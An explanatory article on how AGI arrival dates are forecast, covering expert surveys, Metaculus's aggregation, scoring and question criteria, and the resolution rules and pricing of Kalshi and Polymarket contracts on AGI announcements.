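# Forecasting when AGI will arrive: prediction markets, compute-based models and expert opinion

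## What a forecast of an AGI date says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. In early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing trends put its arrival in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, gave 2047.

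The gap remains in newer results. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, and the date had moved only to 2042. The gap exists partly because people disagree about AI. It also exists because they use one name for different things or attach different assumptions to their dates, and Sarma and colleagues think both matter.

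### Where the dates come from

An expert survey asks people who work on AI for their forecasts. Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading venues. A forecasting platform (mainly Metaculus in this report) collects probabilities from anyone who signs up, scores them when the answer is known, and combines them into a single forecast. On a betting market, traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens by a deadline, so the price is a rough guide to the probability. A compute-based model estimates how much computing it would take to produce AGI and projects when developers will have that much.

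Writers often treat forecasting platforms and betting markets as the same thing. For example, the only date Sarma and colleagues give for "prediction markets", about 2033, comes from Metaculus, where people earn scores but don't trade.

"Compute" means computing resources. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, computers adjust the numbers inside an AI model until it performs well, and the model's training compute is the total number of operations this takes. For example, if a developer runs 10,000 chips for ten million seconds (a little under four months) and each chip sustains 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the training compute is 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The similar term FLOPS usually means operations per second, which measures speed rather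 than the total that forecasters care about.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sorts timelines into model-based ones, which come from an explicit model, and judgment-based ones, which come from groups or notable individuals. The two categories overlap somewhat, since somebody has to use judgment to choose a model's inputs.

### A timeline is a distribution

When a forecaster gives 2035 as the date for AGI, the year is usually a summary of a timeline rather than a claim that AGI will arrive in that year. In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. The following is an invented timeline from a forecaster at the start of 2026.

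| AGI arrives | Probability | Average year within the span | Years after 2026 | Probability × years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% | 2028 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 25% | 2032 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2035 to 2049 | 25% | 2042 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 2050 to 2099 | 15% | 2070 | 44 | 6.6 |
| 2100 or later | 10% | 2300 | 274 | 27.4 |

The median is the date when the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. The top two rows add up to 50%, so the median here is the start of 2035. The middle half of the distribution runs from the start of 2030, when the chance reaches 25%, to the start of 2050, when it reaches 75%.

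The last column adds up to 40 years, which puts the mean at 2066, three decades after the median. Arrivals after 2100 make up a tenth of the probability but account for 27.4 of those 40 years. If the forecaster decides that such late arrivals would average 2500 instead of 2300, the mean jumps to 2086 and the median stays the same. If the forecaster allows any chance that AGI never arrives, there is no finite mean. The median remains usable in both cases, which is a good reason to quote it, but it doesn't show how long the tail is.

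Real timelines have the same lopsided shape. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI when the chance of human-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The gap between the 10% and 50% dates is 18 years, and the gap between the 50% and 90% dates is 35. A compute-based model from Epoch AI, run on its default inputs, had a median of 2036 but only a 70% chance by 2050, according to *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*.

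The early end of a forecast matters as much. The survey that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave, on average, a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

A group's median date can be calculated in different ways. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is the middle respondent's answer. To get 2047, Grace and colleagues took three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, averaged everybody's curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. The two methods can give different dates. For example, one respondent might be certain of AGI by 2030, another might give it 50% by 2040, and a third might give it 30% by 2040 and reach 50% only in 2060. The middle respondent's date is 2040, but by that year the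 averaged curve is already at 60%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require the analyst's judgement.

### Dates with an "if" attached

"2050, given that AGI arrives this century" is easy to confuse with "a 50% chance of AGI by 2050", but it is a conditional forecast, which leaves out every future in which AGI arrives after this century or never. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an election example, in which an ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win and a conditional one is how likely a stock market crash is if they do.

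The difference can be worth years. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. The institute also asked for the year, supposing that this happens, and there the median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out. To drop the supposition, multiply. The chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The plain 50% date therefore falls somewhere between, in the later 2050s if the probability spreads evenly over those years. (This is only approximate, because the middle answers to two questions need not belong to the same expert.)

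The panel's superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047 if AGI arrives by 2100. The survey of researchers also gave 2047, but the match is a coincidence, because the superforecasters' median depends on that condition and uses a different definition of AGI.

Some forecasts depend on conditions that are easy to miss. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that works with compute-based models, expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) qualified this forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with the words "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a large assumption, and the blogger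 Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, treats a deliberate slowdown by AI companies or governments as a real possibility that would lengthen timelines. Someone who thinks a slowdown fairly likely can agree that such an AI would arrive in 2027 without one, and still expect it considerably later overall.

### The milestones that people call AGI

The word AGI covers a whole ladder of events. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

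| Milestone | What has to be true | Capability or use |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of tests | AI passes every test that the question names | Capability |
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability, judged by its worth to one company |
| Most remote work | AI can do nearly all the work that people do at a computer | Capability |
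| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people | Capability |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did | Use |

Metaculus's AGI question belongs in the top row and sets four conditions that AI has to meet. A platform needs conditions it can check, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do many jobs.

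*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, uses the automated coder as its milestone. The group's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, the system in its 2027 forecast. A company with this system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Neither milestone requires an AI that can practise law or repair a boiler. The group cares about these dates because an AI that does AI research could quickly build its successors, so more advanced milestones might follow soon after. The forecast relies on an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, of how much AI was already speeding up work at the company Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check most of that estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly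 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted.

Definitions of the remote-work milestone differ in how good the AI must be and how much it may cost. The AI Futures Project uses "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

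HLMI is a much stricter standard. "Every task" includes physical work, so a brilliant system without competent robots would not qualify, and the machine must also be cheaper than the worker. An AI that did all office work at three times the human wage could satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not this one. The definition excludes only the parts of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

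The researchers who gave 2047 for HLMI gave 2116 for full automation of labour, although the two milestones seem to differ only in that one concerns tasks and the other occupations. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap between the two dates.

Both definitions carried the same instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption", so an occupation counts once machines could do it, even if no firm has replaced its workers. Sarma and colleagues misread the question when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment on top of capability. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have overlooked the instruction too, but that wouldn't change how the milestone is defined.

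### Capability and use

Transformative AI is the only milestone in the table that depends on what happens outside the laboratory. Forecasters often define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth. Its place at the bottom of the table is also the least certain. AI that fell well short of HLMI might transform the economy if people used it everywhere, and a system that met the HLMI definition might stay inside one company for years while regulators and customers decided whether to accept it.

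Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a system with the capability exists somewhere. Then businesses build it into products and daily work. Finally, the effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

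How long the stages will take is uncertain, and precedents differ. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though gaining users is a much smaller change than reorganising an economy. A capable enough AI might also shorten the wait by helping with its own deployment.

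A few definitions fall between what a system can do and whether people use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be commercially available, so a secret system would not count, but it doesn't need to have any customers. Zvi adds other events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That date could come before any effect on employment statistics.

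Which date matters depends on how it will be used. A government worried about dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, has to watch for the first system that has them, because that system could do harm before anyone sells it. Labour and education policymakers can go by the effects on the economy, which Sarma and colleagues expect to leave more time to react.

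## Metaculus questions and the crowd median

Crowd forecasts quoted for AGI usually come from one of two Metaculus questions, which ask when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will arrive. On 26 October 2026, the median date was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. About 1,800 people had forecast on the first question and 1,900 on the second.

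Neither date is a market price. Metaculus isn't a prediction market, according to its *FAQ*. Some of its tournaments pay cash prizes for accuracy, but nobody stakes money on a date for AGI. (Manifold runs a copy of the general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on which users do trade, but in play money.) Traders who feel sure can give their opinion more weight in a market by betting more, while a Metaculus user gets one forecast however sure they are.

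### From 1,900 curves to one date

On a date question, a forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Sliders control where the curve peaks and how far it spreads, and somebody who expects AGI either very soon or much later can combine up to five curves. The two AGI questions run to about 2200. Forecasters can't choose "never", so those who think AGI is impossible have to put their probability after the final date. In August 2025 the crowd put only 1.4% there on the general question, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

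Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and weights forecast number *n* in proportion to *e*<sup>√*n*</sup>, so newer forecasts count more. On a date question, Metaculus uses these weights to average the forecasters' probability curves, and the median of the averaged curve is the date people quote.

The formula gives recent forecasts much more weight. With 1,900 forecasts, the newest counts about ten times as much as one made 200 places earlier, and the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight. The number of forecasters shown on the page is therefore a poor guide to how many opinions shape the date at any moment. Metaculus wants the forecast to respond when opinion shifts without letting a few outliers move it too much. Its rule of thumb is that the square root of the number of forecasters, here about 44 people, have to forecast or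 update before the result changes substantially, so a few dozen people forecasting after an impressive product launch can move the date.

Metaculus also guards against stale opinions by automatically withdrawing a forecast unless its author renews it, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. That is about five weeks for a question that lasts a year, but the safeguard works badly for the weak question. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 with a closing date of 1 January 2200, and 10% of that period is 18 years. A forecast made in 2026 and then forgotten can stay in the average until 2044, losing weight only as newer forecasts arrive.

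By default Metaculus leaves AI forecasters out of the average, although *AI forecasting in 2026* put their accuracy close to the crowd's.

### Scoring when the answer may be decades away

Metaculus scores forecasters with a logarithmic rule, based on the height of a forecaster's probability curve at the date that turns out to be right. Suppose Ann spread a 40% probability evenly over the five years from 2030 to 2034, and Ben spread 10% evenly over the same years. If the system arrives in 2032, the height of Ann's curve is 8% a year and the height of Ben's is 2%. Ann's log score is higher by ln(8/2), or about 1.4. Metaculus also adds a small constant amount to every curve, so that ruling out the right answer doesn't give a score of minus infinity.

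Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule to reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Its *Scores FAQ* shows this with a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. If forecasters' score were the probability they gave to the correct outcome, they would average 0.72 by saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%, so exaggerating would raise their score. Under the logarithmic rule, they average −0.45 by saying 17% and −0.54 by saying 5%, and no answer averages higher than the true probability.

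Final scores are averages over the whole period the question was scheduled to stay open. If a question resolves early, every day from then until the scheduled close counts as zero. On a question such as whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030, only a "yes" can come early, so without the zeros people could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, instead of reporting what they believe.

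On the AGI questions, though, the zeros remove nearly all of the reward. The highest score a date forecast can earn against a flat curve is 183. Someone who held the best possible forecast from October 2026 until general AI arrived in November 2030 would earn that score for four of the 179 scheduled years and finish with about 4 points. Forecasting honestly is still the best strategy, but it hardly affects anyone's ranking. Forecasters presumably take part because the subject interests them, and they have not yet received a final score on either question to learn from.

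### The test for weakly general AI

Metaculus (2023) requires a weakly general AI to pass four tests that a typical college graduate would find easy. It must also be "a single unified software system", so a developer can't combine four specialised programs and call them one AI.

The first item is a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by talking to both. The criteria call for a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. The contest last ran in 2019, but the words "of the type" allow a substitute. Current language models would probably do well in a text-only test if their developers let them pose as human.

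The system must also score 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the system has to work out what "it" refers to. Language models came close to 90% in 2023 and have improved much since then, so this requirement is almost certainly within reach.

The system also has to do the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages, and beat three quarters of the students. The mathematics is easy for the best models of late 2026, but the training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams. That was a sensible guard against memorisation in 2020. Developers now train their models on a large share of the public internet, which is full of practice exams, and they don't publish complete lists of what they used. A leading model's training data very likely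 include more than ten, and an outsider couldn't prove otherwise. If the condition is applied strictly, it may rule out every leading model, however good at mathematics.

The last item is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps, with long stretches between rewards. The Decoder describes the task as exploring all 24 rooms. The system has to learn to do this from the screen in under 100 hours of play. Specialised programs have explored that far after far more practice, but they can't hold a conversation or sit an exam. A modern general model that can see the screen and press the buttons might manage it, but it is hard to be confident because developers have little commercial reason to try.

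Either a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer would settle the question. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Metaculus had not resolved the question as of the end of October 2026.

In late October, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that a system had already met the criteria before 23 September 2026. This can be reasonable, because the question resolves to the day a system met the criteria, even if Metaculus makes that decision much later. Some forecasters probably expect a backdated ruling, while others may not have updated old forecasts.

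### The test for general AI

The general question also requires one unified system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the criteria as they stood in March 2026.

| Item | What the system has to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it | No well-known demonstration |
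| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, from human-readable instructions | No well-known demonstration |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Met; leading models passed 90% in 2024 |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding exercises, on the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers rarely publish results |

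Metaculus had not marked this question as resolved in October 2026 either, and the conversation and robotics items are the likeliest reasons.

The Turing test is much harder than the one in the weak question. Language models have fooled people in short text chats, but in two hours a skilled judge can ask about something from the start of the conversation or request something that no human could do quickly. A model can give itself away by knowing too much, so it has to imitate human limits as well as abilities. Developers also have good reasons to train their models to admit that they are AI. This requirement could therefore remain unmet for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. But one success is enough, provided that Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed.

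The model car is the only item that depends on progress in robotics. The developer may give the system any suitable robotic hands, and again a single success is enough. But the robot has to assemble the car on its own, from small parts that take people many sittings to put together.

Both questions are supposed to stay open until the end of the next century, and some of their tests will surely disappear before then. When a question's source becomes obsolete, Metaculus's administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent. They can also annul (cancel) a question if the rules provide no clear way to settle it. So forecasters have to predict what the administrators will accept as well as what AI will be able to do.

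### How the dates have moved

In 2020 the Metaculus median was about 50 years away, or around 2070, according to Longterm Wiki. The median for the weak question later moved much earlier too, from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, The Decoder reported. Since 2025, the medians have moved both earlier and later.

| Date of forecast | General AI: median (middle half) | Weakly general AI: median (middle half) |
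|---|---|---|
| February 2025 or earlier | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | |
| August 2025 | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) |
| October 2025 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | October 2027 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | August 2028 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |

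The forecast of about 2033 that Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 is now out of date. The crowd has also become less uncertain. Over the year from October 2025, the middle half of its forecast for general AI narrowed from almost 17 years to eight and a half.

Both medians moved later during 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though AI was improving quickly, partly because time passed without general AI arriving. The oldest forecast in the table, from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), gave a 25% chance by 10 October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If somebody held exactly this view and general AI hadn't arrived by 10 October 2026, they would rule out the first 25 points of probability. Their new median would split the remaining 75 points in half, at what was originally the 62.5% mark. That mark falls in early 2034 if the probability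 is spread evenly between 2030 and 2038, or perhaps a year earlier if it thins out towards the end. Their median would therefore have moved three or four years later without their changing their mind about anything.

The crowd's actual median in October 2026 was November 2030, only seven months later than in the old forecast. The crowd now expects considerably faster progress than someone who updated the old forecast only because time had passed without AGI arriving, so a later date doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more sceptical.

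Much of the movement on the weak question also reflects the passage of time. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 20 months ahead at the end of August 2025 and 25 months ahead in July 2026. The forecast date moved 16 months later over those 11 months, so the expected wait grew by 5 months.

Expired probability is a weaker explanation for the shift in the general question in autumn 2025. Between early August and the end of October, the date by which the crowd gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving moved from December 2041 to June 2045. Hardly any probability could have expired in under three months, so either forecasters became more doubtful or different people were forecasting. It is difficult to tell which, because a few dozen people can shift the average. For the same reason, the drop of about two years between July and October 2026 doesn't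 mean that 1,900 people changed their minds.

Odd criteria might also have pushed the weak question's date back. A forecaster who has watched AI master school mathematics without the question resolving may conclude that the rule about training data is holding it up, or that nobody is willing to run the Atari test. They could be more impressed by AI than before and still choose a later date. The forecasts from August 2025 offer weak evidence of this. The crowd gave weakly general AI a 2.3% chance of not arriving before 2200, against 1.4% for general AI. The chance should be no higher for the easier milestone, unless people doubt that anyone will ever certify it. The evidence is weak because Metaculus had shown a figure of 1.5% for weakly general AI in July, and the two questions don't have exactly the same forecasters.

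Metaculus lets users list and vote on "key factors" behind a date, but these don't help much. In March 2026, one factor on the general question, a Chinese war with Taiwan, had 84 votes and was labelled as making general AI come earlier. Strong American regulation of AI companies had the same label, so the labels may have been the wrong way round.

### Whether the criteria make the dates too early or too late

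Metaculus once titled a question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its current titles use only "general AI" and "weakly general AI". The change was wise, since a system could meet either set of criteria without being AGI in the usual sense.

The knowledge exam supports Sarma and colleagues' argument that checkable criteria make the dates too early. The models that scored above 90% on it in 2024 could not replace most professionals, and neither question requires an AI to run a project for weeks or learn a new job from its colleagues. Developers can also train specifically for a known test. Traders on the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the general question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI, but there was so little trading that this is barely more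 than a few people's opinion.

There is also a good argument in the other direction. A question with four conditions resolves only when a system meets the last of them. Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of being achievable by 2030. The chance that all four will be is 41% (0.8<sup>4</sup>) if they are independent and 80% if they always become achievable together. The true figure should lie between these, since progress in one area tends to come with progress in others, but a single slow condition can still delay the resolution. That condition may also be irrelevant to what people want to know. For example, an AI that could do every office job but couldn't build a model car would leave the general question open.

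The direction of the bias therefore depends on which milestone the reader cares about. Both Metaculus dates are almost certainly too early for high-level machine intelligence, which has to do every physical task more cheaply than human workers. A robot that can assemble a model Ferrari may arrive long before one that can rewire a house.

The general question's date could be too early or too late for an AI that can do most remote work. AI has passed the knowledge test and can probably pass the programming one, so the exams probably no longer affect the date much. It now depends mostly on when a robot will have good enough hands and when somebody will organise a convincing two-hour Turing test, neither of which remote work requires. The weak question is even less useful for this purpose, because its date now depends heavily on how strictly Metaculus interprets a rule about SAT exams.

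## Betting contracts on AGI and what their prices mean

People stake money on AGI at Kalshi, an American exchange, and at Polymarket, a market that runs on cryptocurrency, whereas Metaculus forecasters lose no money if their dates are wrong. Kalshi and Polymarket both offer event contracts, in which a YES share pays one dollar if the event happens by the deadline and a NO share pays one dollar if it doesn't. If YES costs 46 cents, NO costs about 54.

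The prices below are from June 2026. The Kalshi prices come from *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *Big Tech & Business*, two pages on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that relays Kalshi's contracts. The Polymarket price comes from *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page on ClearMarket, a site that collects prices and rules.

| Platform | Event that pays | Price of YES |
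|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Any company announces AGI | Before 2029: 64 cents; before 2030: 71 cents; before 2031: 73 cents |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2028: 29 cents; before 2030: 46 cents |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2027: 12 cents |

Kalshi's prices had been rising. On 28 March the any-company contracts stood at 56, 57 and 62 cents for the same deadlines, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). All of these prices predate September 2026, when OpenAI's president said that AGI had more or less arrived. Prices may well have moved since then because of that statement.

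Manifold, the play-money site, has markets on AGI itself as well as on announcements. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* described Manifold traders as evenly split on whether AGI would come before or after 2036.

To infer a date for AGI from prices like these, a reader has to assume that the traders are well informed, that the price equals their own probability estimate, and that the contract pays if and only if AGI arrives by the deadline. The last assumption doesn't hold for the contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, because they pay on an announcement.

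### Announcing AGI and having it

Kalshi's any-company contract requires a company to announce officially and explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, but not that the claim be true. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. The company can be public or private, provided that at least two of the business news outlets on Kalshi's list have covered its finances or profile. Kalshi accepts evidence from the company itself, from filings with the American securities regulator and from 19 news organisations.

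Contracts that cover only OpenAI have shorter rules. Kalshi pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and accepts only OpenAI's word as evidence, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. Polymarket also counts an announcement by an "official representative" of the company. It looks first to official information from OpenAI but will also use a consensus of credible reporting, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. ClearMarket points out that Polymarket has no rule for what happens if its sources disagree. Polymarket leaves the ruling to UMA, a cryptocurrency project whose "optimistic oracle" lets a proposed answer stand unless someone else challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote, so a buyer on Polymarket is betting partly on how they will interpret the wording.

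A play-money market on Manifold, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, had an even looser rule. A claim by any top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman, was enough.

These differences began to matter on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. "Welcome to the AGI era," said Brockman, the company's president, as quoted in Fried's (2026) *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman said he believed Astra met the bar for AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and said "it might be about this model". But OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported.

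Brockman's remarks probably fall short of Kalshi's any-company rule, which requires an official, explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI. Polymarket's rule is harder to apply. Brockman is an official representative, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported his claim without the "might". Press coverage alone could therefore support a respectable case for YES. If he had made the same remarks a year earlier, Manifold's market would very likely have resolved YES.

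Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has made similar claims. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Jacobs, 2026, *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars, and Huang's answer relied on the company not having to last. Kalshi's any-company contracts were still trading days later and in June, so the remark hadn't settled them. Huang declared that AGI had arrived after the Astra launch, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). But Astra is OpenAI's model, and Kalshi requires a company to announce that it has achieved AGI itself.

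None of this shows whether Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside evaluators dispute the claim, and that the organisers of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, one of the tests on which Astra did best, said mastering the test isn't proof of AGI.

Kalshi's any-company contracts depend on whether a company announces that it has achieved AGI, so they can pay YES when AGI doesn't exist and NO when it does. Suppose a start-up that needs investors announces in 2027 that it has achieved AGI, but its system turns out not to be able to do most office jobs. The contracts still pay YES. Now suppose a large laboratory builds a system in 2028 that can do all remote work, but gives it an ordinary version number and never mentions AGI. The contracts pay NO unless another company announces that it has achieved AGI.

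A company might build AGI and never use the word, because its chief executive dismisses the term or because it has legal reasons to avoid it. Days before the Astra launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times. Legal reasons may also apply to OpenAI, since Jacobs notes that some of its terms with Microsoft depend on whether anyone has "achieved" AGI.

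Two traders can agree on the price of a contract on an AGI announcement and still disagree widely about whether AGI will exist. The chance of an announcement is the chance of AGI times the chance that somebody announces it if it exists, plus the chance of no AGI times the chance that somebody announces it anyway. If Kalshi's price of 73 cents for an announcement before 2031 is read as a 73% probability, one trader might reach it by thinking AGI 40% likely by then, with an 85% chance of an announcement if it exists and 65% if it doesn't (0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.73). Another might think AGI only 10% likely but expect companies to claim it anyway, with chances of 91% and 71% (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.73).

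The gap between Kalshi's two sets of contracts suggests that a company's readiness to claim AGI matters a lot. For the 2030 deadline, the contract on an announcement by any company traded at 71 cents and the one on OpenAI at 46. If both prices are probabilities and the rules are close enough to compare, traders saw a 25% chance that some other company would announce AGI while OpenAI did not. Some of that must be the chance that a rival achieves AGI first. But the broader contract covers every company with a little press coverage, and only one of them has to be willing to make the claim.

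A market on whether AGI exists avoids this problem but needs a judge. On Manifold, the judge is normally the person who wrote the question, so traders have to predict one person's opinion of a future system. An exchange that handles real money has reason to prefer an event it can check in the news.

### Money tied up for years

Even if a contract tracked AGI perfectly, its price could differ from the probability informed traders assign to the outcome, because traders who hold their shares until the contract settles can't invest that money elsewhere.

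A trader assigns probability *p* to YES and can earn a yearly return of *r* elsewhere during the *T* years to settlement. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> dollars. A YES share pays *p* dollars on average, so it beats the other investment only if it costs less than *p*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>. By the same reasoning, a NO share is worth buying only below (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If both shares cost more than these limits, the trader buys neither.

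Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Ten years at 4% multiplies money by 1.48, so the trader will pay at most 34 cents for a YES or NO share. A NO share costs 34 cents when YES is at 66 cents, so even a trader who is sure of the 50% estimate has no reason to trade at any YES price from 34 to 66 cents.

| Trader's probability | Years to settlement | Return elsewhere | Interest on the position | Buys YES below | Buys NO when YES is above |
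|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4% | None | 34 cents | 66 cents |
| 50% | 10 | 4% | 3% | 44 cents | 56 cents |
| 50% | 10 | 10% | 4% | 24 cents | 76 cents |
| 5% | 1 | 4% | None | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 0% | 1 | 4% | None | Never | 3.8 cents |

For unlikely events, the band lies mostly above the true probability. A trader who thinks an event has a 5% chance won't correct a price of 8 cents, even though it is 60% above their estimate. Even someone who is certain that an event won't happen has no reason to bet against it at 3 cents when the contract has a year to run. Low prices on contracts with near deadlines therefore tend to exaggerate the chance of AGI. The effect disappears as settlement approaches. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows that the final trades in Polymarket's contract on such an announcement priced YES at a tenth of a cent.

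The band is wide for Kalshi's 2031 deadline too. In June 2026 it was four and a half years away, and 4% a year over that time multiplies money by about 1.19. With YES at 73 cents, buying it makes sense only for somebody whose probability is above 87%, and buying NO only for somebody below 68%. Everyone in between should leave the price alone. (Kalshi can pay YES early if an announcement comes early, which makes the band somewhat narrower on that side.)

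In March 2026, PredictMarketCap listed Kalshi's prices for an AGI announcement at 51% before April 2028 and 48% before July 2028. These can't both be right as probabilities, because any announcement before April is also before July. In principle, a trader who knew nothing about AI could have profited by buying NO for April at 49 cents and YES for July at 48 cents, spending 97 cents. If an announcement came before April, the July share would pay a dollar. If it came between April and July, both shares would pay, and if it came later or never, the April share would pay. But the guaranteed profit was 3 cents on 97 over about two years, or 1.5% a year, which is less than a savings account might pay. Fees might have wiped out even that, so traders had little reason to correct the prices.

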